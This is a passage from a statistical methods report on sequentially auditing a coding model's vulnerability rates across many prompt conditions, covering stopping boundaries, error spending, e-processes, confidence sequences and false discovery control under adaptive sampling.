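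The choice of boundary can decide the result. The published gap for the control system in Tibet has a z-score of about 2.1 after 250 draws. In an audit with five looks, that would be a finding under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary but not under Pocock's. An auditor who chose the boundary after seeing the data could therefore choose whether to report a finding. Pocock's boundary detects large effects earlier. A condition that stayed at 42.1%, the rate reported for Islamic State, would cross it after 50 draws but would need 100 to cross O'Brien and Fleming's.

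Pocock did not recommend his own boundary for stopping early. SAS's software manual *The SEQDESIGN Procedure* explains that the boundary stops a trial at relatively large p-values, which may not persuade anyone. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For five looks, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at every look for Pocock's boundary and about 0.04 at the last look for O'Brien and Fleming's.

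A simpler rule, named after Haybittle and Peto, requires a p-value below 0.001 at every early look and leaves the rest of the 5% for the final look. With four early looks, 0.046 remains. The auditor can time the looks freely and use any valid test. The drawback is that the threshold loosens abruptly at the end, so a condition can miss it at the fourth look, show weaker evidence at the fifth, and still count as a finding.

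Planned looks don't always save draws. At the two-sided 5% level, an audit with a single look needs about 550 draws each for the condition and the baseline to have 90% power against the Tibet effect. Based on the relative sample sizes in *Sequential Analysis*, a Pocock design with two looks would raise the maximum to about 605. The average would be about 427 if the effect is real, but about 596 if the condition is harmless, because sampling would then usually run to the end. Most of 120 conditions may well be harmless, so stopping early only for findings could increase the audit's total number of draws. The auditor also needs to drop unpromising conditions early, which by itself cannot raise the false alarm rate.

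### Error spending, added looks and extensions

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries require the auditor to fix the number and spacing of the looks beforehand, which can be awkward. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe a heart drug trial from the late 1970s and early 1980s whose monitoring board planned seven meetings and used O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. At the sixth meeting, the test statistic was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the meetings had followed the calendar, so the number of new deaths between them varied, contrary to the method's assumptions. In later simulations, this variation usually had little effect on the error rate, but it was unclear what the board should have done if it had wanted an extra meeting.

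Lan and DeMets had by then published a more flexible method. The auditor fixes a spending function α(t), which gives the total false alarm probability allowed by the time a fraction t of the planned draws is in. It starts at zero and reaches the full α at t = 1. The two common choices are

O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Pocock type: α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2.

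The University of Washington notes give an example of the O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function for a one-sided 2.5% test in a trial planned for 200 deaths. The arithmetic is the same for 200 planned draws. If the auditor first looks after 58 draws (t = 0.29), the function allows a total error of 0.00003, which gives a z-score threshold of 4.00. If the z-score stays below that and the next look comes after 110 draws, the function allows a total error of 0.0025. The auditor then sets the second threshold at 2.81, so that the chance of crossing at either look equals 0.0025. The same calculation gives a threshold of 1.97 for the final look.

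The auditor therefore has to fix only the spending function and the planned total, but the results must not influence when the looks happen. DeMets and Lan cite work showing that someone who tries hard to abuse a spending function can double the error rate. The danger is much smaller with the common functions, where even looking more than twice as often in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the error rate.

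Extending an audit past its planned end is more dangerous. Suppose the auditor planned a single test at 250 draws, narrowly missed the threshold, and collected another 250 before testing again. An auditor who took this second look after every miss would have a false alarm rate of 8.3%, and one who took it only after near misses would still exceed 5%. A spending function doesn't help at this point, because the auditor has already used the full 5% by the last planned look.

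Extra data collected before the final test are less of a problem. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, a study ends with 206 participants instead of 198 for reasons unrelated to the results. Recalculating the final p-value threshold lowers it from 0.0216 to 0.0208 and keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

### Does the stopping rule matter to the evidence?

All of these corrections assume that the meaning of the data depends on the auditor's plan. Many statisticians reject this assumption.

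Suppose the baseline rate of vulnerable answers is known to be 19%, and two auditors test the same condition. One plans to take 19 draws, and the other plans to sample until 12 answers are secure. Both end up with 12 secure and 7 vulnerable answers. If the true rate is 19%, the chance of at least 7 vulnerable answers is 5.3% under the first plan and 4.0% under the second. Only the second auditor's result is significant at the 5% level, although both auditors have the same answers from the same model.

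The likelihood of a vulnerability rate p is the probability of the observed results if p is the true rate. Here it is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)¹² for both auditors. According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence about the rate lies in how the likelihood varies with p, so the two auditors have the same evidence. Supporters of the principle argue that a plan only settles what an auditor would have done with results that never occurred, which can't affect what the actual results show. Anscombe took this side in *Sequential Medical Trials* (1963), less than a decade after his phrase about foregone conclusions. He argued that a procedure's error rates are the wrong tool for interpreting data, and that the likelihood principle should replace them.

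Bayesian statistics leads to the same conclusion. A Bayesian multiplies the prior odds of an effect (the odds before seeing the data) by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none. The stopping rule contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so it cancels out. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes simulations by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that illustrate this. Rouder kept sampling until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the sample reached 25. Among simulated experiments that ended with given odds, the effect was still real about as often as those odds implied.

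A frequentist can accept all of this and still object, because frequentists care about how often a method flags a harmless model. Someone who keeps sampling until an ordinary test is significant is certain to report an effect eventually, even if the model is harmless, and the likelihood of the final data doesn't reflect this.

The two views nearly agree when the null hypothesis is a single exact value, such as a rate of 19%. If that value is true, the probability that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the auditor stops. But an auditor rarely knows the baseline exactly, so the null usually covers a range of possible rates. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) points out that the guarantee then holds for an average over the prior on those rates, but not automatically for each rate.

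de Heide and Grünwald show that Rouder's result also depends on the prior. His simulations drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. When they fixed the effect at one plausible size instead, the odds were slightly off for a fixed sample size and badly off under optional stopping. Experiments that stopped early overstated their odds on average. Someone whose prior expresses real beliefs can accept that, since those beliefs cover the whole range of effects, but most Bayesians in practice use a default prior chosen for convenience.

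Jeffreys' prior is a popular default for yes/no outcomes. Under this prior, a vulnerability rate within one point of 0% or 100% is about eight times as probable as one between 18% and 20%. Few auditors would believe that about a coding model. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who used this prior whether they would accept a bet that it made favorable, and most refused. Jeffreys' prior also depends on the stopping rule, so a Bayesian who uses it can't claim that the rule is irrelevant.

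The Bayesian version of the t-test, a standard comparison of averages, is one of the default methods that keep the false alarm rate under control with optional stopping, and it can need fewer samples than the ordinary test. However, de Heide and Grünwald warn against extending this to two-by-two tables, for which the default Bayes factors failed their check with fixed effects. An audit that counts vulnerable and secure answers under a condition and at baseline produces such a table.

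### What a skeptical developer can demand

A developer can reasonably ask how often the auditor's method would have flagged a harmless model. A posterior probability doesn't answer that question if the developer rejects the prior. The auditor could publish only the Bayes factor and let the developer supply the prior odds, but the Bayes factor still depends on the auditor's assumptions about the likely effect size and the baseline rate. An error guarantee avoids this dispute, though the developer must still accept that the draws and grades are sound and that the auditor followed the plan.

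Drug regulators are in a similar position because they must judge evidence from companies that want approval. *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from ICH, the body that coordinates drug regulators' standards, covers trials that change course as data arrive. According to the draft, as quoted by Bretz, Rantell and Koch in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, the common approach is to limit false positives with frequentist methods. The draft also allows Bayesian designs, but these should address false positives too.

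An auditor who expects a dispute should therefore fix the test, the spending function and the maximum number of draws before the first draw, and keep proof of having done so. The auditor can also publish a Bayesian analysis for readers who accept its prior. If the weights are open, the developer can check the error rate by running the whole plan many times with the bare prompt in place of the condition and counting the false alarms.

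Error spending suits a follow-up test of a few named conditions, where the auditor can set the total number of draws for each, but it is a poor fit for the search through 120 conditions. If an allocation rule moves draws towards suspicious conditions, no condition has a planned total, so the fraction t is unknown. The timing of the looks also depends on the results. For that search the auditor needs a test that stays valid whenever sampling stops, such as one based on an e-process.

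## Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

The oldest such test is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Suppose the auditor knows that the baseline rate is 19% and wants to detect a condition with a rate of 27.2%. A vulnerable answer is 0.272/0.19 = 1.43 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one, and a secure answer is 0.728/0.81 = 0.90 times as probable. The auditor starts the likelihood ratio at 1 and multiplies it by 1.43 after each vulnerable answer and by 0.90 after each secure one.

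If the condition is harmless, the expected value of the next factor is 0.19 × 1.43 + 0.81 × 0.90, which is exactly 1 before rounding. The product therefore doesn't grow on average. In a typical harmless audit it shrinks to about 0.01 after 250 draws, but rare runs in which it grows large by chance keep the average at 1.

If the true rate is 27.2%, the logarithm of the product grows on average by

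0.272 × ln 1.4316 + 0.728 × ln 0.8988 = 0.0199 per draw.

The product reaches 20 when its logarithm reaches ln 20 = 3.00, which takes about 151 draws on average if overshoot is ignored. The product always crosses 20 on a vulnerable draw and lands somewhere between 20 and 28.6. Including this overshoot raises the average to about 158 draws, and the average could not exceed 169. Single audits vary widely, with about half finishing within 120 draws and one in six needing more than 250.

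Wald's test also has a lower threshold. For a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, his approximations give thresholds of 0.90/0.05 = 18 and 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105. The auditor flags the condition if the likelihood ratio reaches the upper threshold first and drops it if the ratio reaches the lower one first.

The test depends heavily on the two rates chosen at the start. If a condition's true rate is below about 22.9%, the product tends to shrink, so the auditor would usually drop a condition that raises the rate from 19% to 22%. A wrong baseline is worse, because if the true baseline is 22% rather than 19%, the product for a harmless condition has about a 50% chance of eventually reaching 20.

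### Evidence as a betting account

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running measure that is an e-value at every stopping time. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the "e" stands for both evidence and expectation.

An e-process can be understood as the balance of a betting account. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets on each draw, at odds that are fair or unfavorable under the null hypothesis that the condition is harmless. After each draw, the auditor reinvests whatever is left. A growing balance is evidence against the null, because the auditor could not expect to make a profit if the null were true.

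Wald's test is one of these accounts. Let X be 1 for a vulnerable draw and 0 for a secure one. The factors 1.43 and 0.90 are then the two values of

1 + λ(X − 0.19), with λ = 0.53,

where λ is the size of the bet. If the condition's rate is below 19%, the expected factor is below 1, so the account tests the whole null p(c) ≤ 0.19. When the null and the alternative are both single known rates, no other bet has a higher expected log growth than the likelihood ratio.

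The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If W(t) is the account after t draws and the null is true, then

P(W(t) ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose an auditor stops the first time the account reaches 20. The expected value of the account when the auditor stops is at most 1. If the account ever reaches 20 with probability q, that expected value is at least 20q, so q is at most 1/20.

At most 5% of harmless audits ever reach an account of 20, so an auditor who flags a condition only when its account reaches 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5% under any stopping rule. The auditor can stop because the money ran out or because of something unexpected in the results. In the Wald example, the actual rate is about 4.4% even with unlimited sampling, because the account can overshoot 20.

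This removes the difficulty with extending an audit. If an account stands at 15 after 250 draws and the auditor finds money for more, the account continues from 15. The auditor can also multiply the results of separate audits, so an 8 followed by a 3 on fresh draws makes 24, even if the 8 prompted the second audit. The product has to include losing audits too, because an auditor who opens a new account after every bad run gets a new 5% chance of a false alarm each time.

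The account may also reach 25 and then fall back to 8. The auditor can still flag the condition at the 5% level because Ville's inequality covers the whole path. But the e-value at that point is 8, so it would be wrong to report 25 as the e-value.

For some null hypotheses, no single account works. Ramdas and colleagues instead have the bettor play many games at once, each against a different part of the null, and count only the account with the lowest balance. An auditor who doesn't know the baseline rate could run one account against each possible rate.

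### When the baseline is unknown

Paired draws are simpler. After each pair, the auditor takes the difference D between the two grades, which is 1, 0 or −1 as before, and multiplies the account by

1 + λD, with λ from 0 up to 1.

If the condition is harmless, the expected value of D is at most zero, so the expected factor is at most 1 for any baseline rate.

Suppose first that all tasks are equally difficult, so that the two answers in a pair are independent. If the vulnerability rates are 27.2% for the condition and 19% for the baseline, only the condition's answer is vulnerable in 0.272 × 0.81 = 22.0% of pairs, and only the baseline answer is in 0.728 × 0.19 = 13.8%. The best bet is λ = (22.0 − 13.8)/(22.0 + 13.8) = 0.23, and the log growth is about 0.0095 per pair. Reaching 20 then takes about 317 pairs, or 634 draws, ignoring overshoot, compared with 151 draws when the baseline is known.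 It takes more draws because the baseline answers add noise, which halves the growth per pair, and because each pair uses two draws.

When tasks differ in difficulty, pairing answers to the same task recovers much of the loss. Suppose the tasks are the 10 hard and 40 easy ones from the earlier example, and the condition adds 8.2 points on every task. The two answers now differ in only 17% of pairs, and a larger share of those differences match the direction of the true effect. The best growth is about 0.0203 per pair, so the account needs about 148 pairs, or 295 draws.

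In CrowdStrike's headline result, 68 of 250 answers were vulnerable under the condition and 48 of 250 at baseline. The best possible likelihood ratio from these totals is about 9.5, even for someone who knew both observed rates in advance. That is well short of 20, although the same gap is significant in an ordinary test. Results by task, which CrowdStrike did not publish, might change this conclusion. If the answers had differed in only 44 of the 250 same-task pairs, 32 one way and 12 the other, the best bet in hindsight would have taken the account to about 110.

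As a third option, an auditor with many conditions can measure the baseline once and test each condition against a cautious upper limit. If 5,000 baseline draws give a rate of 19%, the one-sided 99% upper limit is about 20.3%. The auditor tests each condition against 20.3% and flags it when the account reaches 25, which allows a 4% error. For any one harmless condition, the total false alarm rate is at most 1% + 4% = 5%. A condition with a true rate of 27.2% needs about 236 draws and, if there are 120 conditions, another 42 for its share of the baseline. This is fewer draws than same-task pairing needs in the example above, but only because so many conditions share the baseline.

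In a paired test, by contrast, the auditor can't reuse a baseline answer they have already graded. If they know that answer was secure, D can only be 0 or 1, so the bet gains on average even for a harmless condition.

### How to choose the bets

The size of the bet affects only the account's growth rate. With independent pairs, the best λ is 0.23. Betting half as much reduces the growth rate by about a quarter, and betting twice as much makes the account shrink over time, even though the condition raises the vulnerability rate.

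The bet with the highest expected log growth is called the Kelly bet. It depends on the true rates, which the auditor doesn't know, so the auditor has to hedge across possible rates or learn them from the data.

Hedging means splitting the starting money among several bets and adding up the accounts, which statisticians call the method of mixtures. With five equal shares, the total is never less than a fifth of what the best bet alone would have earned. In the worst case, the best of the five therefore has to reach 100 rather than 20, which takes about 487 independent pairs instead of 317. Hedging usually requires fewer extra pairs than this, because the other bets often make money too. Ramdas and colleagues stress that the shares need not express anyone's beliefs about the alternatives.

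Learning means estimating the Kelly bet from earlier pairs. For paired grades the estimate is

λ = (condition-only pairs − baseline-only pairs) / (all pairs that differ).

After 22 pairs of one kind and 14 of the other, the next bet would be 8/36 = 0.22. Early estimates are unreliable, so it is sensible to start with small bets and cap them, for example at 0.5. Wang uses approximate Kelly bets in the test of chart-reading models and scores each pair 0, ½ or 1 instead of −1, 0 or 1.

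Bharti and colleagues use a method called online Newton step. After each outcome it moves the bet towards the value that would have earned more on that outcome, and the moves get smaller as results accumulate. They keep bets between −½ and ½, since their test looks for deviations in both directions. An auditor looking only for less secure code would use 0 to ½. The bound they give on the expected stopping time is proportional to

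(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(αΔ²)),

where Δ is the true mean difference. Halving the uplift therefore takes a little over four times as many pairs.

In all these methods, the auditor sets each bet before seeing the result it applies to. If an auditor instead looked at the results first, then bet λ = 0.5 on pairs with D = 1 and nothing on the rest, the account could only grow. A harmless condition at a 19% baseline produces a pair with D = 1 about 15% of the time, and eight such pairs take the account past 20. The auditor would therefore flag every harmless condition, after about 52 pairs on average.

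A less obvious version of this mistake is to take the alternative from the data under test. If the baseline were known to be 19%, bets designed for a rate of 27.2% would give CrowdStrike's 68 vulnerable answers out of 250 a value of 144. But 27.2% comes from those same 250 draws, so 144 is not a valid e-value. An auditor who had instead spread the money evenly over all rates from 19% to 100% beforehand would have ended with about 12.5, or about 33 if the range had been 19% to 50%. Either range is valid if the auditor chooses it before the first draw, but only the second would have led to a finding.

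The same rule covers everything else that affects the payoff. An auditor who sees a grade, changes the judge's instructions and regrades old answers is betting on known results. The auditor can change the instructions for future draws without invalidating the test, as long as the change applies equally to the condition and the baseline.

### Confidence sequences

A flag alone doesn't give the size of the uplift. For that, the auditor can run one account for every candidate value v, testing whether the true uplift equals v, with factors of

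1 + λ(D − v).

The auditor puts half of each account's starting money on the uplift being above v and half on its being below. When an account reaches 20, the auditor rules out its value of v. The values that remain form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that shrink as results come in. The account for the true uplift has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so with probability at least 95%, every interval contains the true uplift. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

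Confidence sequences can also account for a tolerance. If the auditor regards an uplift of up to 5 points as harmless, they can flag the condition once the whole interval lies above 5 points.

These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. For 250 independent pairs with an estimated uplift of 8.2 points, the ordinary 95% interval is about ±7 points. A standard confidence sequence that is tightest near 250 pairs gives about ±11 points, so its interval includes zero. Narrowing it to ±7 points takes about 600 pairs.

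The auditor can permanently discard any value the test has ruled out. If no values are left, either the audit is among the 5% that wrongly rule out the true value, or an assumption has failed, perhaps because an online provider replaced the model partway through.

Robbins, Darling and others developed confidence sequences decades ago, but Ramdas and colleagues say that the subject remained a small niche until around 2017.

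### What anytime validity costs

The table compares three tests against a known 19% baseline. Each has a false alarm rate of about 5% or less and 90% power if the true rate is 27.2%. The figures are approximate, and those for Wald's test ignore overshoot.

| Test | Average draws at 27.2% | Average draws at 19% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Wald's two thresholds | 120 | 110 | None |
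| Flag at 20, give up at 315 | 145 | 310 | 315 |

The third test needs about a third fewer draws if the effect is real, but about 40% more if the condition is harmless. Its maximum must be higher than 220 because the guarantee also covers stopping times the auditor never uses. The pattern is similar for independent pairs. A fixed-size test needs about 450 pairs, while an account with the best bet needs a maximum of about 640 and an average of about 300 if the effect is real. Learning the bet from the data increases the number of pairs needed.

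Wald's test does well in both columns because its lower threshold drops harmless conditions early. The auditor can add a lower threshold to any account without raising the false alarm rate, since stopping there never produces a flag. Adding one reduces power somewhat, because a few real effects look weak by chance in the early samples and get dropped.

These tests reduce the number of draws most when the effect is large. If a condition's true rate were 42.1%, the figure reported for Islamic State, an account with bets designed for 27.2% would reach 20 after about 34 draws, and one with bets designed for 42.1% would reach it after about 21. With the group-sequential boundaries described earlier, an auditor could not flag the condition before the first look at 50.

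### Tests that use a known budget

Most auditors know roughly how many draws they can make, so they don't need all the protection of a test that allows unlimited sampling. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) studies how to bet when sampling must end after N draws. It shows that the best bet depends on how much the account still has to grow and how many draws are left. The auditor should stay close to the Kelly bet if the account is on schedule and bet more if it is behind, but can bet less if it is ahead.

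In their example, the null rate is 50%, the true rate is 60%, 20 draws are left and the account still stands at 1. The Kelly bet multiplies the account by 1.2 or 0.8, so the account grows too slowly and reaches 20 in fewer than 0.1% of cases. A much larger bet, which multiplies it by 1.75 or 0.25, succeeds about 13% of the time. The larger bet will probably ruin the account, but that doesn't matter because there are no draws after the deadline.

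The best policy depends on the unknown true distribution, so Taga and colleagues trained a neural network to choose between half the estimated Kelly bet, the full Kelly bet and the maximum bet. They trained it on 500,000 simulated tests with random distributions, nulls and deadlines, and tried it on six sets of real measurements of DNA methylation and humidity, with 100 observations per test. The network had the highest chance of rejecting by the deadline in five of the six sets and came close in the other. A separately trained version also improved power for yes/no outcomes like an audit's grades, though most experiments used continuous data. The false alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how well the network learned, because each bet uses only past results and stays within the allowed range.

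*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor can recover the full power of a fixed-size test when only the chance of rejecting by the deadline matters and the null and alternative are both single distributions. The best e-process in this case equals, at any moment, the probability under the null that the fixed-size test will reject given the results so far, divided by that probability at the start. Taga and colleagues credit Koning and van Meer with the related result that an analyst can make a classical test valid under continuous monitoring without losing power, wherever the necessary probabilities can be calculated.

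In the running example, a fixed-size test with 250 draws and a known 19% baseline flags a condition if at least 59 answers are vulnerable, which happens about 4% of the time when the condition is harmless. The auditor can stop at the 59th vulnerable answer, because later draws can't change the result. If the true rate is 27.2%, stopping this way takes about 215 draws on average, which saves only 35, and the power is still about 91%. For normally distributed data, Clerico and colleagues find that the optimal test never stops early.

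They therefore also consider rewards that shrink with time, such as one that falls by 63% every T draws. These rewards favor larger bets than Kelly's, and an impatient auditor can bet too much. The approximately optimal constant bet is sure to detect a real effect eventually only if T is at least 1 divided by the Kelly growth rate. In the running example, that is 1/0.0199, or about 50 draws.

Clerico and colleagues also describe a way to reduce overshoot. Suppose the account stands at 16. A vulnerable draw would take it to 22.9, but anything above 20 is wasted. The auditor can lower the factor for a vulnerable draw from 1.43 to 1.25, which is just enough to reach 20, and raise the factor for a secure draw from 0.90 to 0.94. The expected factor under the null is still 1, and the account loses less if the draw is secure.

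### Sequential evaluation of language models

Several 2026 papers apply these methods to language models, mostly to measure benchmark accuracy. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's score on a large pool of questions and stops when the 95% confidence interval is 5 points wide. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, is not anytime-valid because it groups the questions using the same answers that it then uses to calculate the interval. In a simulation designed to expose this weakness, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true score 16.1% of the time at stopping, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

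*CELEUS* saves labels by using a small model to predict how the large model will score on each question. It samples questions more often where the prediction seems less reliable, and corrects for this with weights like those described earlier. The small models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the evaluated models had up to 72 billion. On MMLU, a benchmark with questions from many subjects, it needed a median of 3,242 labels, compared with 8,144 for plain betting with uniform sampling. On two text classification benchmarks, it saved 54% and 62%. Bad predictions make the interval shrink more slowly but don't invalidate it.

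An auditor could do the same, using a static analyser as the cheap predictor and human reviewers as the expensive graders. *CELEUS* runs the large model on the whole pool first, so it reduces the amount of grading but not the amount of generation. It would suit an auditor who already has thousands of answers and can pay experts to check only a few hundred.

*CELEUS* also adds a margin for the difference between the pool and the wider population of questions, which is less than half a percentage point for a pool of more than 100,000 questions. Under the same formula and error allowance, a single vulnerability rate measured on 50 tasks would need a margin of ±21 percentage points, even if the tasks were chosen at random.

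*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses the records of earlier models to decide which questions to ask a new one. In its experiments on synthetic data, uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules. Part of the reason is that a question with a small chance of selection gets a large weight, and an unlucky result with a large weight can empty the account unless every bet is small. In the earlier example, steering 80% of the pairs to one task gives the other task a weight of 2.5, so λ can't exceed 0.4.

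*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is when to stop sampling answers to one question because the most common answer is clear. Its version of Wald's test worked well in practice but had no error guarantee, probably because the leading answer, and so the hypothesis, comes from the same data as the test. The paper's alternative keeps a separate e-process for every answer. In experiments with five models and four benchmarks, this method's error rate stayed below the stated limit, and the number of samples grew as the leading answer became harder to distinguish, as the theory predicts.

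An auditor who picks the worst-looking condition and tests it on the draws that made it look bad has the same problem. Keeping an account for every condition from its first draw avoids this, but a threshold of 20 for each account is too low when 120 are open.

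## Error control across many conditions when the data guide sampling

An auditor who opens 120 accounts for a harmless model and flags every condition whose account reaches 20 can expect up to six false alarms. The simplest remedy is again to divide the 5% by 120, which raises the threshold to 120 × 20 = 2,400 and works however the auditor allocates the draws. Because accounts grow exponentially, the number of draws needed rises proportionally less than the threshold. With a known baseline of 19%, a condition with a rate of 27.2% needs about 391 draws to reach 2,400, compared with 151 to reach 20.

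An auditor who only wants a list of conditions to study more closely can control the false discovery rate (FDR) instead and use fewer draws. But the standard FDR procedure assumes that the results for different conditions are independent or positively related, and adaptive sampling can break this assumption even when every draw is independent.

### How one condition's luck changes another's sample

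Suppose conditions A, B and C are all harmless, each with a vulnerability rate of 19%, and the auditor has 300 draws. Each condition gets 50, and the remaining 150 go to the one with the highest number of vulnerable answers. B has 12 out of 50, or 24%. If A has 9 and C has 8, B gets the extra draws, and its observed rate will probably fall back towards 19%, since its expected total is 40.5 out of 200. If A has 14 instead, A gets the extra draws, and B stays at 24% with a sample of 50. B's first 50 answers are the same in both cases, so chance variation in A's results changes B's sample size and therefore its final result.

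The direction of the dependence varies with the allocation rule. If the auditor stops sampling each condition once it is flagged, an early flag on A frees draws for B and C, giving both more chances to be flagged. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021) point out in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* that even an equal split of draws can produce dependence if the auditor uses the results to decide when to stop.

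Each account is still valid on its own. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two requirements for this. A condition's account must stay unchanged when the auditor samples something else. When the auditor samples a harmless condition, its expected factor must be at most 1, given all earlier results and the choice of condition. Fresh draws satisfy the second requirement because B's next answer doesn't depend on why the auditor chose B, even if the reason was A's results.

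### Jamieson and Jain's bandit method

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payoffs. Jamieson and Jain (2018) treat multiple testing as such a problem in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*. In audit terms, the auditor knows the baseline rate and picks a condition for each draw. The auditor tries to flag most of the harmful conditions with as few draws as possible, while keeping the FDR below a level δ at all times.

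Their method measures evidence with always-valid p-values. If a condition is harmless, the chance that its always-valid p-value ever falls to x or below is at most x. Jamieson and Jain derive these p-values from confidence sequences. After t draws with an observed rate above the baseline, the p-value is at most

log₂(2t) × exp(−t × (observed rate − baseline)² / 4).

The constant 4 simplifies proofs but makes the bound looser than necessary. With an observed rate of 27.2% against a baseline of 19%, this bound would take about 3,300 draws to fall to 5%, so they advise using sharper bounds in practice. An auditor who already keeps accounts can instead use 1 divided by a condition's highest balance so far, which is an always-valid p-value by Ville's inequality.

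The next draw goes to the unflagged condition with the highest upper confidence bound, which is its observed rate plus a margin that shrinks as draws accumulate. A condition at 22% with a margin of 15 points comes before one at 24% with a margin of 8 points. This directs draws to conditions that have high observed rates and to those the auditor still knows little about.

The auditor uses the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, the standard method for controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), to decide which conditions to flag. For a target FDR of δ, the auditor sorts the p-values of all n conditions from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most δk/n, and flags the k conditions with the smallest p-values. With 120 conditions and δ = 5%, the p-value must be at most 1/2,400 to flag a single condition, but six conditions can be flagged together if each p-value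 is at most 1/400. If the p-values are independent, the FDR is at most δ. If they can depend on each other in any way, the FDR can be up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times δ, a factor of about 5.4 for 120 conditions.

Jamieson and Jain tried to avoid applying that whole factor. In their argument, every condition has an endless list of draws prepared in advance, and the allocation rule only decides how far down each list the auditor reads. The lowest p-value that each list would ever produce doesn't depend on the allocation rule, so these lowest values are independent of each other. The p-value that the auditor sees is never below the lowest one, so a set of conditions that passes BH's test also passes it with the lowest values. However, it may not be the largest set that passes with those values, and the usual proof for BH covers only the largest. For other passing sets, Jamieson and Jain prove a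 weaker bound of 4δ ln(9/δ). Their algorithm therefore runs BH at a level of δ/(6.4 ln(36/δ)), or about 0.0012 when δ is 5%.

Xu and colleagues apply a sharper bound to the same argument. Under this bound, BH at level α has an FDR of at most α(1 + ln(1/α)), so the auditor can run it at about δ/ln(16/δ), which is 0.0087 for δ = 0.05. For an audit of 120 conditions, the general correction for any dependence is slightly milder, at 0.05/5.4 = 0.0093. The argument about lists gives the milder correction only with more than about 175 conditions. With either correction, each flagged condition in the running example needs roughly 85 more draws.

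Jamieson and Jain nevertheless recommend running BH at δ itself, as they did in their experiments. They believe the correction is partly an artifact of their proof, because each p-value approaches a limit after very many draws, and these limits are independent. But a few hundred draws per condition may leave the p-values far from their limits, and Xu and colleagues note that the bound for passing sets can't be improved in general. A developer who is publicly accused could fairly object to the uncorrected level.

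Even when all real effects are the same size, adaptive sampling reduces the number of draws needed. In simulations that aimed to find 95% of the real effects, an equal split needed at least about three times as many draws as the bandit method. In theory, ignoring constants, the bandit method needs about n/Δ² draws, where Δ is the smallest real effect, while an equal split needs at least (n/Δ²) ln(n/k) if k of the n conditions have an effect.

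For auditors who need to control the family-wise error rate, the method has a second stage. The auditor takes extra draws from the conditions on the FDR list and moves those that pass a higher threshold to a stricter list. The auditor divides the error rate by roughly the number of conditions outside the FDR list, plus a safety margin, instead of by the total number of conditions. For 120 conditions with 20 on the FDR list, the divisor is 115, so in an audit of this size the second stage gains almost nothing over dividing by 120.

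The argument about lists also requires independent draws across conditions and a known baseline. If the conditions share one estimated baseline, their p-values are correlated and only the general correction is safe.

### The e-BH procedure

The e-BH procedure, which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas devised, replaces p-values with e-values and needs no correction for dependence. The auditor sorts the n accounts from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th account is at least

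n / (αk).

The auditor then flags the k conditions with the largest accounts. The table below lists the thresholds for 120 conditions at 5%. Its last column gives the average number of draws for a condition with a rate of 27.2% and a known baseline of 19%, ignoring overshoot.

| Conditions flagged together | Evidence each one needs | Draws for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 391 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 357 |
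| 6 | 400 | 301 |
| 12 | 200 | 266 |
| 24 | 100 | 232 |
| 120 | 20 | 151 |

Suppose the largest accounts are 3,100, 900, 700, 650, 490 and 410, and the others are all below 100. The second and third accounts fall short of the 1,200 and 800 needed for two or three findings. But the sixth is above the 400 needed for six, so the auditor flags all six conditions. With a threshold of 2,400 for every condition, the auditor would have flagged only one.

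The proof takes a few lines. Let R be the number of flagged conditions. Each of them has an account of at least n/(αR). If a flagged condition i is harmless, it adds 1/R to the false share, and since its account Eᵢ is at least n/(αR),

1/R ≤ αEᵢ/n.

A harmless condition that the auditor doesn't flag adds nothing, which is also no more than αEᵢ/n. Summing over all the harmless conditions gives

false share ≤ (α/n) × (sum of Eᵢ over harmless conditions).

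Each Eᵢ has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most n of them, so the expected false share is at most α. The expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related, so the proof holds for any allocation rule and any dependence between the conditions.

The auditor can measure the baseline rate once and test every condition against a cautious upper limit on it. If that limit has a 1% chance of being too low, running e-BH at 4% keeps the total FDR at or below 5%. A single finding then needs an e-value of at least 3,000, while six findings together need at least 500 each.

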